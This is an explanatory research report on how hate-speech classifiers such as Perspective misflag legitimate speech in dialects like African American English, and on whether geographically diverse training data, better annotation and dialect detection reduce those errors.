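# Regional dialects and hate-speech classifiers: does geographically diverse training data reduce the misflagging of legitimate speech?

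## What does it mean for a classifier to misflag legitimate speech?

A hate-speech classifier is a program that scores text for a category such as hate speech and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Social media companies, news sites and chatbot makers use classifiers because people write more than their staff could read. Classifiers sometimes miss abuse and sometimes flag text that isn't abusive. The second error is called a misflag, or false positive, and it can affect speakers of some dialects more than others. A dialect is a form of a language shared by a region or community, with its own systematic patterns of vocabulary, grammar and spelling.

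In African American English (AAE), a rule-governed dialect that many Black Americans speak, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", and speakers of the dialect hear no insult in it. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, gave the AAE sentence a score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. A site that held back every comment scoring above 80% would have held back the AAE sentence and published the other at once.

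AAE is a community dialect, used by a social group whose members live in many places, whereas Nigerian English and Rioplatense Spanish, the Spanish of the Buenos Aires region, are regional varieties. Recognising either kind in a short post is a separate research problem.

### From labelled examples to a hidden post

Building a classifier starts with collecting examples. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual steps and where bias can enter. Harmful posts make up no more than about 3% of Twitter, so a random sample would give annotators, the people who label the examples, mostly harmless text to read. Dataset builders therefore tend to search for slurs and heated topics. This saves money, but certain words then appear in the dataset mainly in abusive posts.

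Annotators then label each text according to written guidelines, often with no other information. Sap and colleagues point out that those who labelled Perspective's training data didn't know who was speaking or to whom. During training, the program adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches the annotators' labels as closely as possible. If annotators routinely mark a dialect's ordinary words as rude, a well-trained classifier will do the same.

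The finished classifier returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold. The operator decides what happens to text that scores above it. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to commenting software for news sites, describes one system built on Perspective, with a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose text scores above that gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, the software keeps it off the page and sends it to a human moderator, who accepts or rejects it. A misflag in that system means a warning and a delay for the writer, while automatic removal means the writer loses the post. In a chatbot, where a guard model (a language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe) may do the screening, the user may get a refusal.

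### Hateful, offensive or toxic?

Whether a flag is a mistake depends on what the classifier is supposed to find, and datasets differ on this. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members, and it labels merely offensive language separately. Of the 24,783 tweets in its dataset, 19,190 are labelled "offensive" and only 1,430 "hate speech", so a single "abusive" class that merged the two would consist mostly of tweets that are offensive but not hate speech.

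*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar scheme. A hateful tweet attacks, threatens or promotes violence against people because of a characteristic such as race or gender. An offensive tweet may contain insults or swearing but doesn't target people for such a characteristic. Under these definitions, "I saw his ass yesterday" is clearly not hateful, though an annotator who goes by swear words might call it offensive.

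Toxicity is a broader category still. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found that the annotation scheme for the training data let a comment count as toxic for rudeness alone, whether or not it seemed likely to make anyone leave. They also found researchers using the toxicity score to measure hate speech without mentioning the difference. A high toxicity score for a harmless sentence is still an error, but we cannot infer from it how often a classifier built for hate speech would make the same error.

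### Counting the errors

The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate texts that a classifier flags. The miss rate is the share of hateful texts that it fails to flag. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are hateful, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common hate is in the traffic. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

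When hateful posts are rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if its false-positive rate is low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 of a million posts (0.2%) are hateful and the classifier catches 80% of them, or 1,600. If it also flags 1% of the 998,000 legitimate posts, it makes 9,980 wrong flags, and only about 14% of all its flags are right. Now suppose the false-positive rate is 2% for speakers of one dialect. In a million of their posts, with the same amount of hate and the same miss rate, the wrong flags double to 19,960 and precision, the share of flags that are right, falls to about 7%.

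| Illustrative case, per million posts | Hateful posts caught | Legitimate posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% hateful, false-positive rate 1% | 1,600 | 9,980 | 14% |
| 0.2% hateful, false-positive rate 2% | 1,600 | 19,960 | 7% |
| 50% hateful, false-positive rate 1% | 400,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 50% hateful, false-positive rate 2% | 400,000 | 10,000 | 98% |

The lower rows show why a test set with a large share of hateful examples can hide differences in misflagging between dialects. When half the examples are hateful, one dialect can have twice the false-positive rate of another but nearly the same precision.

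A base rate of 0.2% is realistic. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, using 540,000 tweets that represented a single day in September 2022 and were labelled by trained native speakers. The earlier HateDay sample, from the same day, gave an average of 0.7%, with 1.7% in India and 0.2% in Kenya. HateDay counted attacks on political groups as hate, which probably explains part of the gap.

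Precision also changes with the threshold, so researchers often report average precision, which summarises it over all thresholds. To calculate it, they rank the texts by score, note the precision at each hateful text going down the list, and average those values. If a list of ten texts has its two hateful ones in first and fourth place, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75%. Random ranking gives a figure close to the base rate. On English tweets, Perspective's score for attacks on identity reached an average precision of 58.9% on academic datasets but only 10.1% on HateDay's representative sample. The 10.1% is well above chance but far too low for automatic removal.

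Newer models still had this difficulty. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues found no threshold at which a classifier was both precise and thorough. They also asked GPT-5.1, a large language model from OpenAI, to label the tweets directly, and it caught a high share of the hateful ones only by flagging many harmless ones. Many of the wrongly flagged tweets were offensive but not hateful, and others quoted or mentioned someone else's hate speech.

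Classifiers are better at ranking posts for human review. In the same data, about half of hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, estimated that moderators could find 60% of hateful tweets by reviewing the top-scoring 1%, or roughly 9,200 tweets a day. Reviewers can clear a misflagged post if they understand the dialect.

### How one threshold produces unequal errors

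An operator can apply the same threshold to everyone and still misflag one group's legitimate posts more often. Suppose the scores of legitimate posts form a bell curve and the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average. About one legitimate post in a hundred will be misflagged. Now suppose a common word in some dialect raises the scores of its speakers' legitimate posts by just over a quarter of a standard deviation. About two in a hundred of their legitimate posts will then be misflagged, double the original false-positive rate.

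*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan et al., 2019) treats such shifts as one form unintended bias can take, but cautions that not every difference in scores is harmful. Its measures compare a group with the rest of the data. One measures how reliably abusive texts from the rest of the data score higher than the group's harmless texts. Because it doesn't depend on a threshold, it detects poor ranking that a lucky choice of threshold might hide.

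Raising the threshold for a dialect reduces misflagging without letting more abuse through if the scores of its hateful posts have risen by the same amount as those of its legitimate ones. If only the legitimate posts' scores have risen, the higher threshold brings the false-positive rate back to 1% but misses more abuse. With an initial miss rate of 20%, and hateful scores spread as widely as legitimate ones, the miss rate rises to about 28%. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) warn in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that making a system less sensitive to a dialect also reduces the protection its speakers receive. A classifier that separates harmless from hateful posts more cleanly would avoid this trade-off, and better training data is one way to try to build it.

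### Perspective and its closure

Much of the evidence on dialect comes from tests of Perspective. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and offered it for free, eventually in 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues identified 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers tested Perspective itself in 83 of them and, in most of the others, used it as a measuring tool, for example to grade the output of language models or filter the text used to train them.

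A Perspective score of 0.95 does not mean that 95% of readers would object to a comment, or that the comment is especially severe. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. It also retrained the model without publishing version numbers. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) ran a well-known set of prompts through a later version and found that about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic, while 232 had changed the other way. Prompts with non-American words, names and regions had larger changes towards non-toxic, so old audits of regional varieties may no longer be accurate.

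The 95% score therefore applies to the version of Perspective that was running in 2019. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) still found bias against the dialect in Perspective and in the open-source Detoxify models.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and cites falling demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which they collected between May and August 2026. Researchers can still analyse those scores and match them to the original texts where these remain available, but after the shutdown they will not be able to score a new sentence, rescore an old one with a word changed, or recover the model behind an earlier audit. Perspective's prominence in this literature does not prove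 that it was worse than its rivals, because Jigsaw published more about its tool than most companies do and outsiders could test it.

### The abuse that classifiers miss

A classifier that flagged nothing would have a false-positive rate of zero, but it would miss all abuse. That would harm some of the same people, since the groups whose speech classifiers misflag are often the targets of abuse, as Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) observed in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found signs that Perspective underrated the toxicity of anti-Black posts, much as annotators with stronger racist beliefs did, though the correlations were weak. Five months after the day that Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues sampled, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

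How often both errors affect the same community is less certain. Most evidence of dialect misflagging concerns varieties of English, while most evidence of missed abuse concerns languages with little training data. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in eleven languages and found that one made both errors most often in the same language. They also found that counting only false positives can make a language that a system handles very badly look like the one it treats most fairly.

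The central question is therefore whether, at an equal miss rate, a classifier trained on spatially diverse data flags a smaller share of legitimate posts in regional varieties and community dialects than one trained on examples from only a few places. Spatially diverse data means labelled examples deliberately drawn from many places. The two classifiers should have the same design and the same number of labelled training examples. The comparison should also include a classifier trained on local data, meaning labelled examples from the one place where the classifier will be used, because a small local dataset might work better than a large mixed one. Community dialects are the harder test, because collecting text from more places does not guarantee more text from a community that is a minority in most of them.

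## How do researchers find dialects in online text?

Linguists describe a dialect as a set of features that tend to occur together in a group's language. No speaker uses all of them all the time. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, compare them to switches that people turn on and off to suit the occasion. Anyone's post can therefore contain many dialect features, a few or none.

In AAE, "I be tripping" describes a habit, not something the speaker is doing now. Speakers can also leave out the copula, the linking verb "is" or "are", as in "he running". Singapore English has particles such as "lah" and "leh", which go at the end of a sentence and signal the speaker's attitude. It also has a passive formed with "give", so "the boy give the dog bite" means the dog bit the boy.

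*Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification* (Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2017) quotes a Nigerian tweet containing "u dey tweet". The word "dey" comes from Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, and marks an action as ongoing or repeated. In African American English (AAE) tweets, "dey" can be a spelling of "they", so a search for single words can easily confuse two dialects.

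Collecting posts by region works better for a regional variety than for a community dialect such as AAE, whose speakers are a minority in most places. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, point out that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American. Suppose a hypothetical dataset takes 1,000 posts from each of 100 cities worldwide, ten of them American. If AAE speakers write a tenth of the posts in those ten cities, and a fifth of their posts contain recognisable AAE, the dataset will have 200 such posts out of 100,000. Adding more cities outside the United States would reduce that share.

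### Posts with a location attached

Most large studies start from geotagged posts, which are labeled with the place they were sent from, but few posts have geotags. Huang and Carley (2019), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter*, collected 41 billion tweets from 20 million users and found a location tag on 2.31% of them and exact coordinates on 0.55%. About a quarter of the users had tagged at least one tweet, so researchers can locate many more posts if they apply one tag to a user's other posts. Geotagging also varies widely by language. More than 40% of users writing in Indonesian had used a geotag, compared with fewer than 3% of those writing in Korean.

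People who geotag also write differently from people who don't. In *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015) compared tweets carrying GPS coordinates with tweets by people who had named a city in their profile, across the ten largest American metropolitan areas. Judging by first names, the GPS group was about two years younger on average and included slightly more women. Its tweets contained local non-standard words, such as "hella" and "yinz", about 50% more often. A test set built from GPS-tagged tweets may therefore contain more dialect than the tweets a classifier normally processes.

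A geotag records where a phone was, which may not be where its owner lives or learned to speak. In New York, geotagged tweets over-represented Manhattan and under-represented Brooklyn, perhaps because people were posting from work. Researchers can also estimate the location of users who never geotag. Jurgens and colleagues placed 132 million people at the geographic centre of their friends' locations. This method is accurate to within tens of kilometres, which is enough to identify a city but not a neighbourhood. Huang and Carley found that people who don't geotag tend to have friends who don't either.

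### Inferring African American English from the census

Blodgett and colleagues wanted to find AAE without searching for a fixed list of words, which would find only the AAE they already knew about. They took 59.2 million geotagged American tweets from 2013, posted by 2.8 million people, and looked up each tweet's census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. For each user, they averaged the shares of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents in the places the user had tweeted from. They treated these averages as a rough clue to the language the user might use, not as a measure of the user's race.

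Their model has four word lists, or "topics", one for each census category, and it learns how common every word is in each. It starts with provisional assignments of words to topics and revises them one at a time. Leaving aside a small smoothing term, the probability of assigning a word to topic *k* is proportional to

*s*ₖ × (*n*ₖ + 10*c*ₖ) / (*n* + 10)

where *s*ₖ is the word's current share of topic *k*, *n* is the number of other words in the tweet, *n*ₖ is how many of those currently belong to topic *k*, and *c*ₖ is the census share for the author's neighbourhoods. Take an author whose neighbourhoods are 60% Black and a tweet of ten words. If none of the other nine words belongs to the African American topic, the fraction is 6/19, or 0.32. If all nine do, it is 15/19, or 0.79. The wording of a tweet can thus outweigh the map, and one author can write some tweets in AAE and others in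 standard English.

The researchers then collected every tweet by users whose language the model estimated to be at least 80% African American-associated. This produced the TwitterAAE corpus of 830,000 tweets and a comparison set of 7.3 million tweets in language associated with white neighbourhoods. Much of the later research on bias in hate-speech classifiers uses this corpus or the model behind it.

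To check that they had found AAE, the researchers looked for features that linguists had already documented. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in the African American topic as in the others, and "sholl", for "sure", was about 1,800 times as common. Habitual "be" was 12 times as frequent in the AAE corpus as in the comparison set. Within the corpus, though, it was most frequent in tweets that the model scored between 70% and 80%, and rarer in those scoring higher. The highest-scoring tweets were shorter, which may explain the drop, but a higher score still doesn't reliably indicate more AAE grammar.

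The model counts words without analysing grammar, so any word that is more common in Black neighbourhoods can enter the African American topic, even if it reflects what people there discuss rather than their dialect. An early version with only two topics, African American and everything else, put Spanish words in the African American one. With four topics, the Spanish words moved to the "Asian" topic, which collected foreign languages in general. The method also needs detailed official statistics on a group that largely shares a dialect. Blodgett and colleagues acknowledge that AAE is an unusually favourable case, since many language communities have no official recognition.

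### Telling countries apart by their grammar

Researchers can keep subject matter from affecting the results by ignoring vocabulary. In *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages*, Dunn (2021) used a program to learn thousands of grammatical patterns from large collections of text. One pattern is a noun, a verb of transfer, a noun for a living thing and another noun, as in "He gave Bill coffee." Dunn then counted the patterns in web pages and tweets from many countries and trained a classifier to predict the country from the counts.

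For 14 national varieties of English, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.96 on web pages and 0.92 on tweets. (F1 combines precision with the share of each country's samples that the classifier finds, and 1 is perfect.) A classifier given single words scored 1.00, but partly by spotting names such as "Christchurch" and "Brisbane", which are little evidence of how New Zealanders and Australians speak. The grammatical differences were spread over many patterns. On the web data, Dunn removed the most useful patterns in 100 successive rounds, and the English score fell by only about 10%. On Twitter, Malaysian English was the easiest to recognise (0.99) and Canadian English the hardest (0.81).

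These scores apply to blocks of 1,000 words (about 59 tweets), not to single posts. Dunn pooled the tweets partly to dilute the influence of tourists and other visitors, since the data contain no check on whether an author is local. The method also defines dialects by country and counts AAE as part of American English, so a dataset could cover all 14 countries well and still contain hardly any AAE. By contrast, Wong (2026), in *Language, Place, and Social Media*, found that conventional text classifiers failed to pick up dialect differences between Reddit communities devoted to particular countries and cities.

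### Detecting one feature at a time

A classifier can tell where a text comes from without recognising its dialect. Demszky, Sharma and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features*, using transcripts of Indian and American conversations. They trained a language model to separate the two countries' transcripts, which it did without error. They then ranked the Indian transcripts by how strongly the model classified them as Indian, and compared this with a ranking by the number of Indian English features a linguist had marked. The correlation was −0.17, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation, so the classifier had probably learned to use topics and names instead of dialect.

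They then tried detecting features directly instead. For each of 22 features of Indian English, they wrote about five minimal pairs, or pairs of sentences that differ only in that feature, such as "I was there yesterday only" and "I was there just yesterday", or "chair is black" and "the chair is black". A model trained on these pairs ranked the transcripts much closer to the way the linguist did, with a correlation of 0.70.

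On ten features with plenty of test data, detectors trained on minimal pairs scored an average of 0.848, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on 9,392 labelled utterances gave almost the same result, 0.842, though the larger dataset did better on a measure that gives more weight to precision. Minimal pairs take little enough work that they can be written for dialects with no labelled data. The detectors easily found features tied to a particular word but had more trouble with missing words, scoring 0.746 for a dropped copula. They did no better than chance on uncountable nouns used as countable ones, as in "all the musics". A linguist also has to list the features in advance, and the tests used transcribed speech, which has none of the improvised spelling of social media.

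### Rewriting standard English into dialect

Multi-VALUE generates dialect text instead of searching for it. Ziems and colleagues wrote rules for 189 grammatical features across 50 English dialects, based on an atlas compiled by linguists. To form the Singapore passive, for example, a program finds an ordinary passive such as "the boy was bitten by the dog" and changes it to "the boy give the dog bite". The program always applies features that the atlas lists as obligatory in a dialect, and it applies rare features 30% of the time and those in between 60% of the time.

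Because the program changes a sentence's grammar but not its meaning, the correct label stays the same. A researcher can therefore give a classifier the same sentence in two dialects and attribute any change in score to the grammar, which is impossible with posts collected from different people. Native speakers checked the output, and each of the 92 rules with enough judgements was right more than 81% of the time. But errors accumulate when several rules apply at once. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the rewritten questions in Chicano English but only 66.1% in Indian English, where the program makes more changes.

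Text rewritten by Multi-VALUE also differs from what people post. The rules leave out vocabulary and follow linguists' spellings, and the project excludes creoles, so it would not produce "sholl" or Nigerian Pidgin. Leaving out vocabulary matters a great deal for hate-speech detection, because the word "ass" raises the toxicity score of "I saw his ass yesterday". A classifier could pass every Multi-VALUE test and still misflag that sentence.

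The researchers also used their rules to make training data for a question-answering model. Trained on standard English, the model averaged 77.3 points across standard English and five dialects. Training on a mixture of dialect features raised this average to 80.0 but lowered the standard English score by 1.2 points. Training separately on each dialect raised the average to 81.1. However, the dialect test sentences were artificial and came from the same rules as the training data.

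### Language identification as an early test of diverse data

Before analysing posts, researchers and companies often run a program that identifies each post's language and discards posts that aren't in the language they want. Blodgett and colleagues found that a popular tool, langid.py, labelled 13.2% of the tweets in their AAE corpus as not English, against 7.6% in the comparison set. Twitter's own tool had a similar gap. The researchers read 300 of the rejected tweets and found only three that were clearly in another language. English-only filters like these remove AAE disproportionately from any dataset built after them, including the training data for a hate-speech classifier. In a talk on their work, Jurgens and colleagues quoted a 2005 paper that had called language identification a solved problem, based on nearly 100% accuracy on ten European languages.

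They corrected langid.py by overruling it whenever their census-based model gave a high probability that a tweet was English. Recall, the share of English tweets recognised as English, rose from 80.1% to 99.5% for AAE. That figure overstates the improvement, because the same model both selected the AAE tweets for the test and made the corrections. A follow-up paper, *A Dataset and Classifier for Recognizing Social Media English* (Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor, 2017), tested the correction on hand-labelled tweets from around the world, where it raised langid.py's recall from 88.6% to 93.0%. Retraining the tool on labelled tweets raised recall to 94.0%, and combining retraining with the correction raised it to 95.7%. Retraining on 2.2 million tweets that langid.py had labelled itself barely helped, since the tool often gave wrong labels with high confidence scores.

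Jurgens and colleagues built a training set that was diverse by design. They looked for people who wrote in one language, requiring at least 20 tweets, 95% of which an existing tool had assigned to the same language. They then gave that label to all of the person's tweets, including tweets the tool had labeled differently. This produced 97.8 million tweets from 197 countries. About 9% of the tweets had a changed label, and a manual check of 500 of these found the new label correct in 98.6% of cases. They also added Wikipedia articles and discussions, religious and legal texts, slang dictionaries, the AAE tweets from Blodgett and colleagues, and artificial mixtures of two languages.

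They trained a new character-based neural network, EquiLID, on a sample of this material. On geographically diverse tweets in 53 languages, EquiLID's average F1 was 0.598 when every language counted equally, compared with 0.234 for langid.py and 0.217 for CLD2, another common tool. The gap was much smaller when every tweet counted equally (0.982, compared with 0.960 and 0.930), because the older tools already handled the most common languages well.

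The researchers also collected 984,000 tweets containing health-related English words from cities in 25 countries. Nearly all were in English, so a good tool should have labelled them that way. The older tools missed more of them in poorer countries, and EquiLID narrowed that gap, improving recall by 23.9% in Nigeria and 17.4% in India. A tool that labelled everything English would have scored perfectly on this test, but EquiLID's results on the multilingual benchmarks show that it doesn't do this.

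This is encouraging but incomplete evidence for diverse training data. EquiLID differed from the tools it was compared with in both design and data, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Data probably account for much of the gain. In an earlier experiment, retraining langid.py on tweets in about 70 languages raised its F1 on that benchmark from at most 0.769 to 0.879. But those tweets were closer in style to the test material as well as more varied. Jurgens and colleagues gave no separate score for AAE. Their selection rule may also have made heavy dialect users less likely to be included, because it excluded anyone whose tweets the existing tools misidentified more than 5% of the time.

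The same remedy is harder to apply to hate speech. Jurgens and colleagues could correct millions of language labels with little effort because a person's other tweets are good evidence of the language of a disputed one. But those tweets don't show whether a particular tweet is hateful, so someone who understands the dialect has to read it and decide.

Language identification has continued to improve. Dunn and Edwards-Brown (2024), in *Geographically-Informed Language Identification*, trained separate models for 16 world regions, each limited to languages likely to occur there plus 31 international ones. Average F1 rose by 1.7 to 10.4 points, depending on the region, though accuracy still differed between populations. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports a score increase from 0.53 to 0.72 on a benchmark of closely related languages and dialects, but errors are still common.

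*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that common quality filters also remove AAE more often than mainstream American English, and that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in open collections used to train language models. The paper also cites a speech recogniser for Irish that was trained on data balanced across the dialects but still recognised some of them more accurately than others.

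## Why do classifiers flag African American English more often?

In 2019, two research teams trained classifiers on the public datasets then used in hate-speech research, and in both studies the classifiers flagged African American English (AAE) more than other English, often about twice as much. There is evidence for three causes: dataset builders over-collected AAE tweets that contain slurs and swearing, annotators misread the dialect, and AAE speakers more often use words that classifiers treat as abusive. These can all be true at once, and part of the gap may not be error.

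### The 2019 measurements

Sap and colleagues used two datasets of tweets. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues sorted the 2017 dataset into "hate speech", "offensive" and neither. The 2018 dataset, by Founta and colleagues, has 99,996 tweets sorted into "hateful", "abusive", "spam" and none of these. Neither dataset records the writer's dialect, so the researchers estimated it from the words of each tweet, using the census-based model by Blodgett and colleagues. For each dataset, they then trained a neural network on most of the tweets and tested it on the rest. Each percentage below covers only the tweets that annotators did not give a particular label, and is the share of them that the classifier gave that label. "White-aligned" tweets are those whose wording the dialect model associates with white neighbourhoods.

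| Training data | Label wrongly given | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2017 dataset | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 2017 dataset | None | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 2018 dataset | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018 dataset | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 2018 dataset | None | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The rates for "offensive" and "abusive" come from classifiers that Sap and colleagues built themselves. The team also ran Perspective on the same tweets, but reported only correlations for it. A news item from the University of Washington's Allen School wrongly attributes the rates to a tool used by Twitter.

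The large gaps are in the milder categories. On the 2017 dataset, the classifier wrongly labeled white-aligned tweets as "hate speech" more often than AAE tweets. The 46.3% covers every tweet not labeled "offensive" in the dataset, and about a quarter of such tweets in the dataset as a whole are hate speech. Some of the 46.3% may therefore be hateful tweets that the classifier labeled too mildly, rather than harmless tweets that it misflagged.

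The classifiers were also less likely to miss an AAE tweet that should have been flagged. The one trained on the 2018 dataset failed to flag 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of such AAE tweets. Spam may explain some of that difference, but the classifier behaved much as if it had a lower threshold for flagging AAE, catching more abuse and misflagging more harmless posts. If the miss rate were the same for both groups, the gap in misflagging would probably be smaller than these figures suggest.

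The pattern held on other tweets. In the large Twitter collection by Blodgett and colleagues, the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset put the average probability of being offensive at 38.7% for AAE tweets and 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. Sap and colleagues also used 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey, and the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors.

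Davidson and colleagues covered more datasets with a simpler method. Besides the 2017 and 2018 datasets, they used one by Waseem and Hovy, a partly overlapping one by Waseem, and one by Golbeck and colleagues. They trained a logistic regression classifier on each dataset. This type of classifier gives every word or short phrase a weight and adds up the weights. They expected any bias to come mainly from the data rather than the type of classifier. They then ran all five classifiers on random samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE and 14.5 million by people who wrote mostly in white-aligned English, again according to the model by Blodgett and colleagues.

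| Training data | Label | AAE tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| 2017 dataset | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| 2017 dataset | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and colleagues | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| 2018 dataset | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
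| 2018 dataset | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

In nine of 11 comparisons, the classifiers flagged AAE tweets at a higher rate. The exceptions were the "racism" labels in the two datasets that Waseem worked on, which the classifiers rarely assigned. Most of the racist examples in that data are anti-Muslim, so the classifiers had seen little anti-Black language. Nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse, so these figures are the share of all tweets that each classifier flagged, not false-positive rates.

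### Collecting tweets by keyword

Collecting tweets by searching for slurs can link a dialect to abuse before anyone labels the tweets. The 2017 dataset started from more than a thousand terms in Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate-speech vocabulary. According to Davidson and colleagues, a few of those terms are common in AAE and appeared on Twitter far more often than the others, so the search returned a disproportionate amount of AAE. Annotators then labelled most of the dataset "offensive".

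Suppose tweets containing "finna", an AAE word for "about to", are no more abusive overall than other tweets. Someone building a dataset by searching for slurs might still collect 1,000 tweets with "finna", 900 of them abusive, and 1,000 other tweets, 500 of them abusive (these numbers are invented). A classifier trained on this dataset will learn to treat "finna" as a sign of abuse, even though every label is correct. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) also makes the point that a model can learn and amplify a false link between AAE and abuse from perfectly annotated data.

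Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's toxicity score correlated with AAE at 0.31 in the 2017 dataset and 0.45 in the 2018 one, but at only 0.06 in 100,000 tweets drawn at random from the collection by Blodgett and colleagues. Perspective therefore seems to score AAE in the hate-speech datasets as much more toxic, relative to other tweets in the same dataset, than AAE in ordinary tweets. The comparison is rough and somewhat exaggerates the difference, because AAE makes up a small share of ordinary tweets, which by itself lowers the correlation.

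Relying less on keywords did not remove the problem. Founta and colleagues began the 2018 dataset with a random sample, then added tweets with both a Hatebase term and a negative tone. The classifiers that Davidson and colleagues trained on it still flagged AAE about twice as often. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) sorted the dataset's tweets by topic and found that some topics were both unusually common in AAE and unusually likely to be labeled abusive. A cleaner test would compare two datasets that differ only in whether their builders used keywords, but neither 2019 team ran one.

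Spatially diverse data would still have this bias if its builder searched a hundred cities for the same list of slurs. Sabadin and colleagues add that AAE is a dialect of English, which has more training data than any other language. They conclude that a shortage of data can't be the whole problem, and that what classifiers learn from the examples matters too.

### What annotators misread

Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators would judge AAE differently if they knew it was AAE. They took 1,351 tweets from the 2017 and 2018 datasets and recruited three groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. One group saw only the tweet, another was also told its likely dialect, and the third was also told the author's likely race. Five people in each group rated every tweet.

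When workers weren't told a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race, they answered "yes" for AAE tweets 42.5% of the time when asked whether the tweet could offend anyone. This fell to 33.1% among workers told the dialect and 30.1% among those told the likely race. When asked whether the tweet offended them personally, workers answered "yes" 26.9% of the time without this information and 18.0% of the time when told the likely race. The smaller fall among workers told the dialect, to 23.2%, may be due to chance.

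These results show that the same tweets can get quite different labels depending on what annotators know. They are weaker evidence that the workers had come to understand the dialect. The instructions for both informed groups explained that the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are harmless in AAE or among Black speakers, so workers may have just followed the hint. Some may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, and three-quarters of the workers were white. Garg and colleagues warn that this kind of prompting sometimes encourages annotators' implicit biases instead of suppressing them. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so it is unclear how much better-informed annotators would reduce the gap in misflagging.

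*Annotators with Attitudes* looks at which annotators find AAE offensive. In its first study, 641 Americans answered questions about their beliefs and rated 15 posts, including five in AAE without swear words, such as one that begins "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off". People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the AAE posts racist, with a correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Higher scores were more strongly associated with lower racism ratings for anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.57. None of the beliefs the researchers measured predicted how offensive people found the AAE posts.

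In the second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, and this time the AAE posts could contain swear words and slurs. Conservative annotators rated AAE as more offensive and more racist than others did, and the difference in racism ratings was largest for posts containing the n-word in its "-a" spelling. This form is a reclaimed slur, one that the people it once demeaned have adopted, and many Black speakers use it in a friendly or neutral way. Annotators therefore seem to disagree more about particular words than about the dialect as a whole.

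The researchers expected white annotators to find AAE more offensive than Black annotators did, but in the first study there was no significant difference. Only 13% of those 641 participants were Black, and five posts without swearing are a narrow test. Still, the result counts against assuming that more diverse annotators will fix the labels by themselves. Whether annotators know the dialect may matter more, and not all Black Americans speak it.

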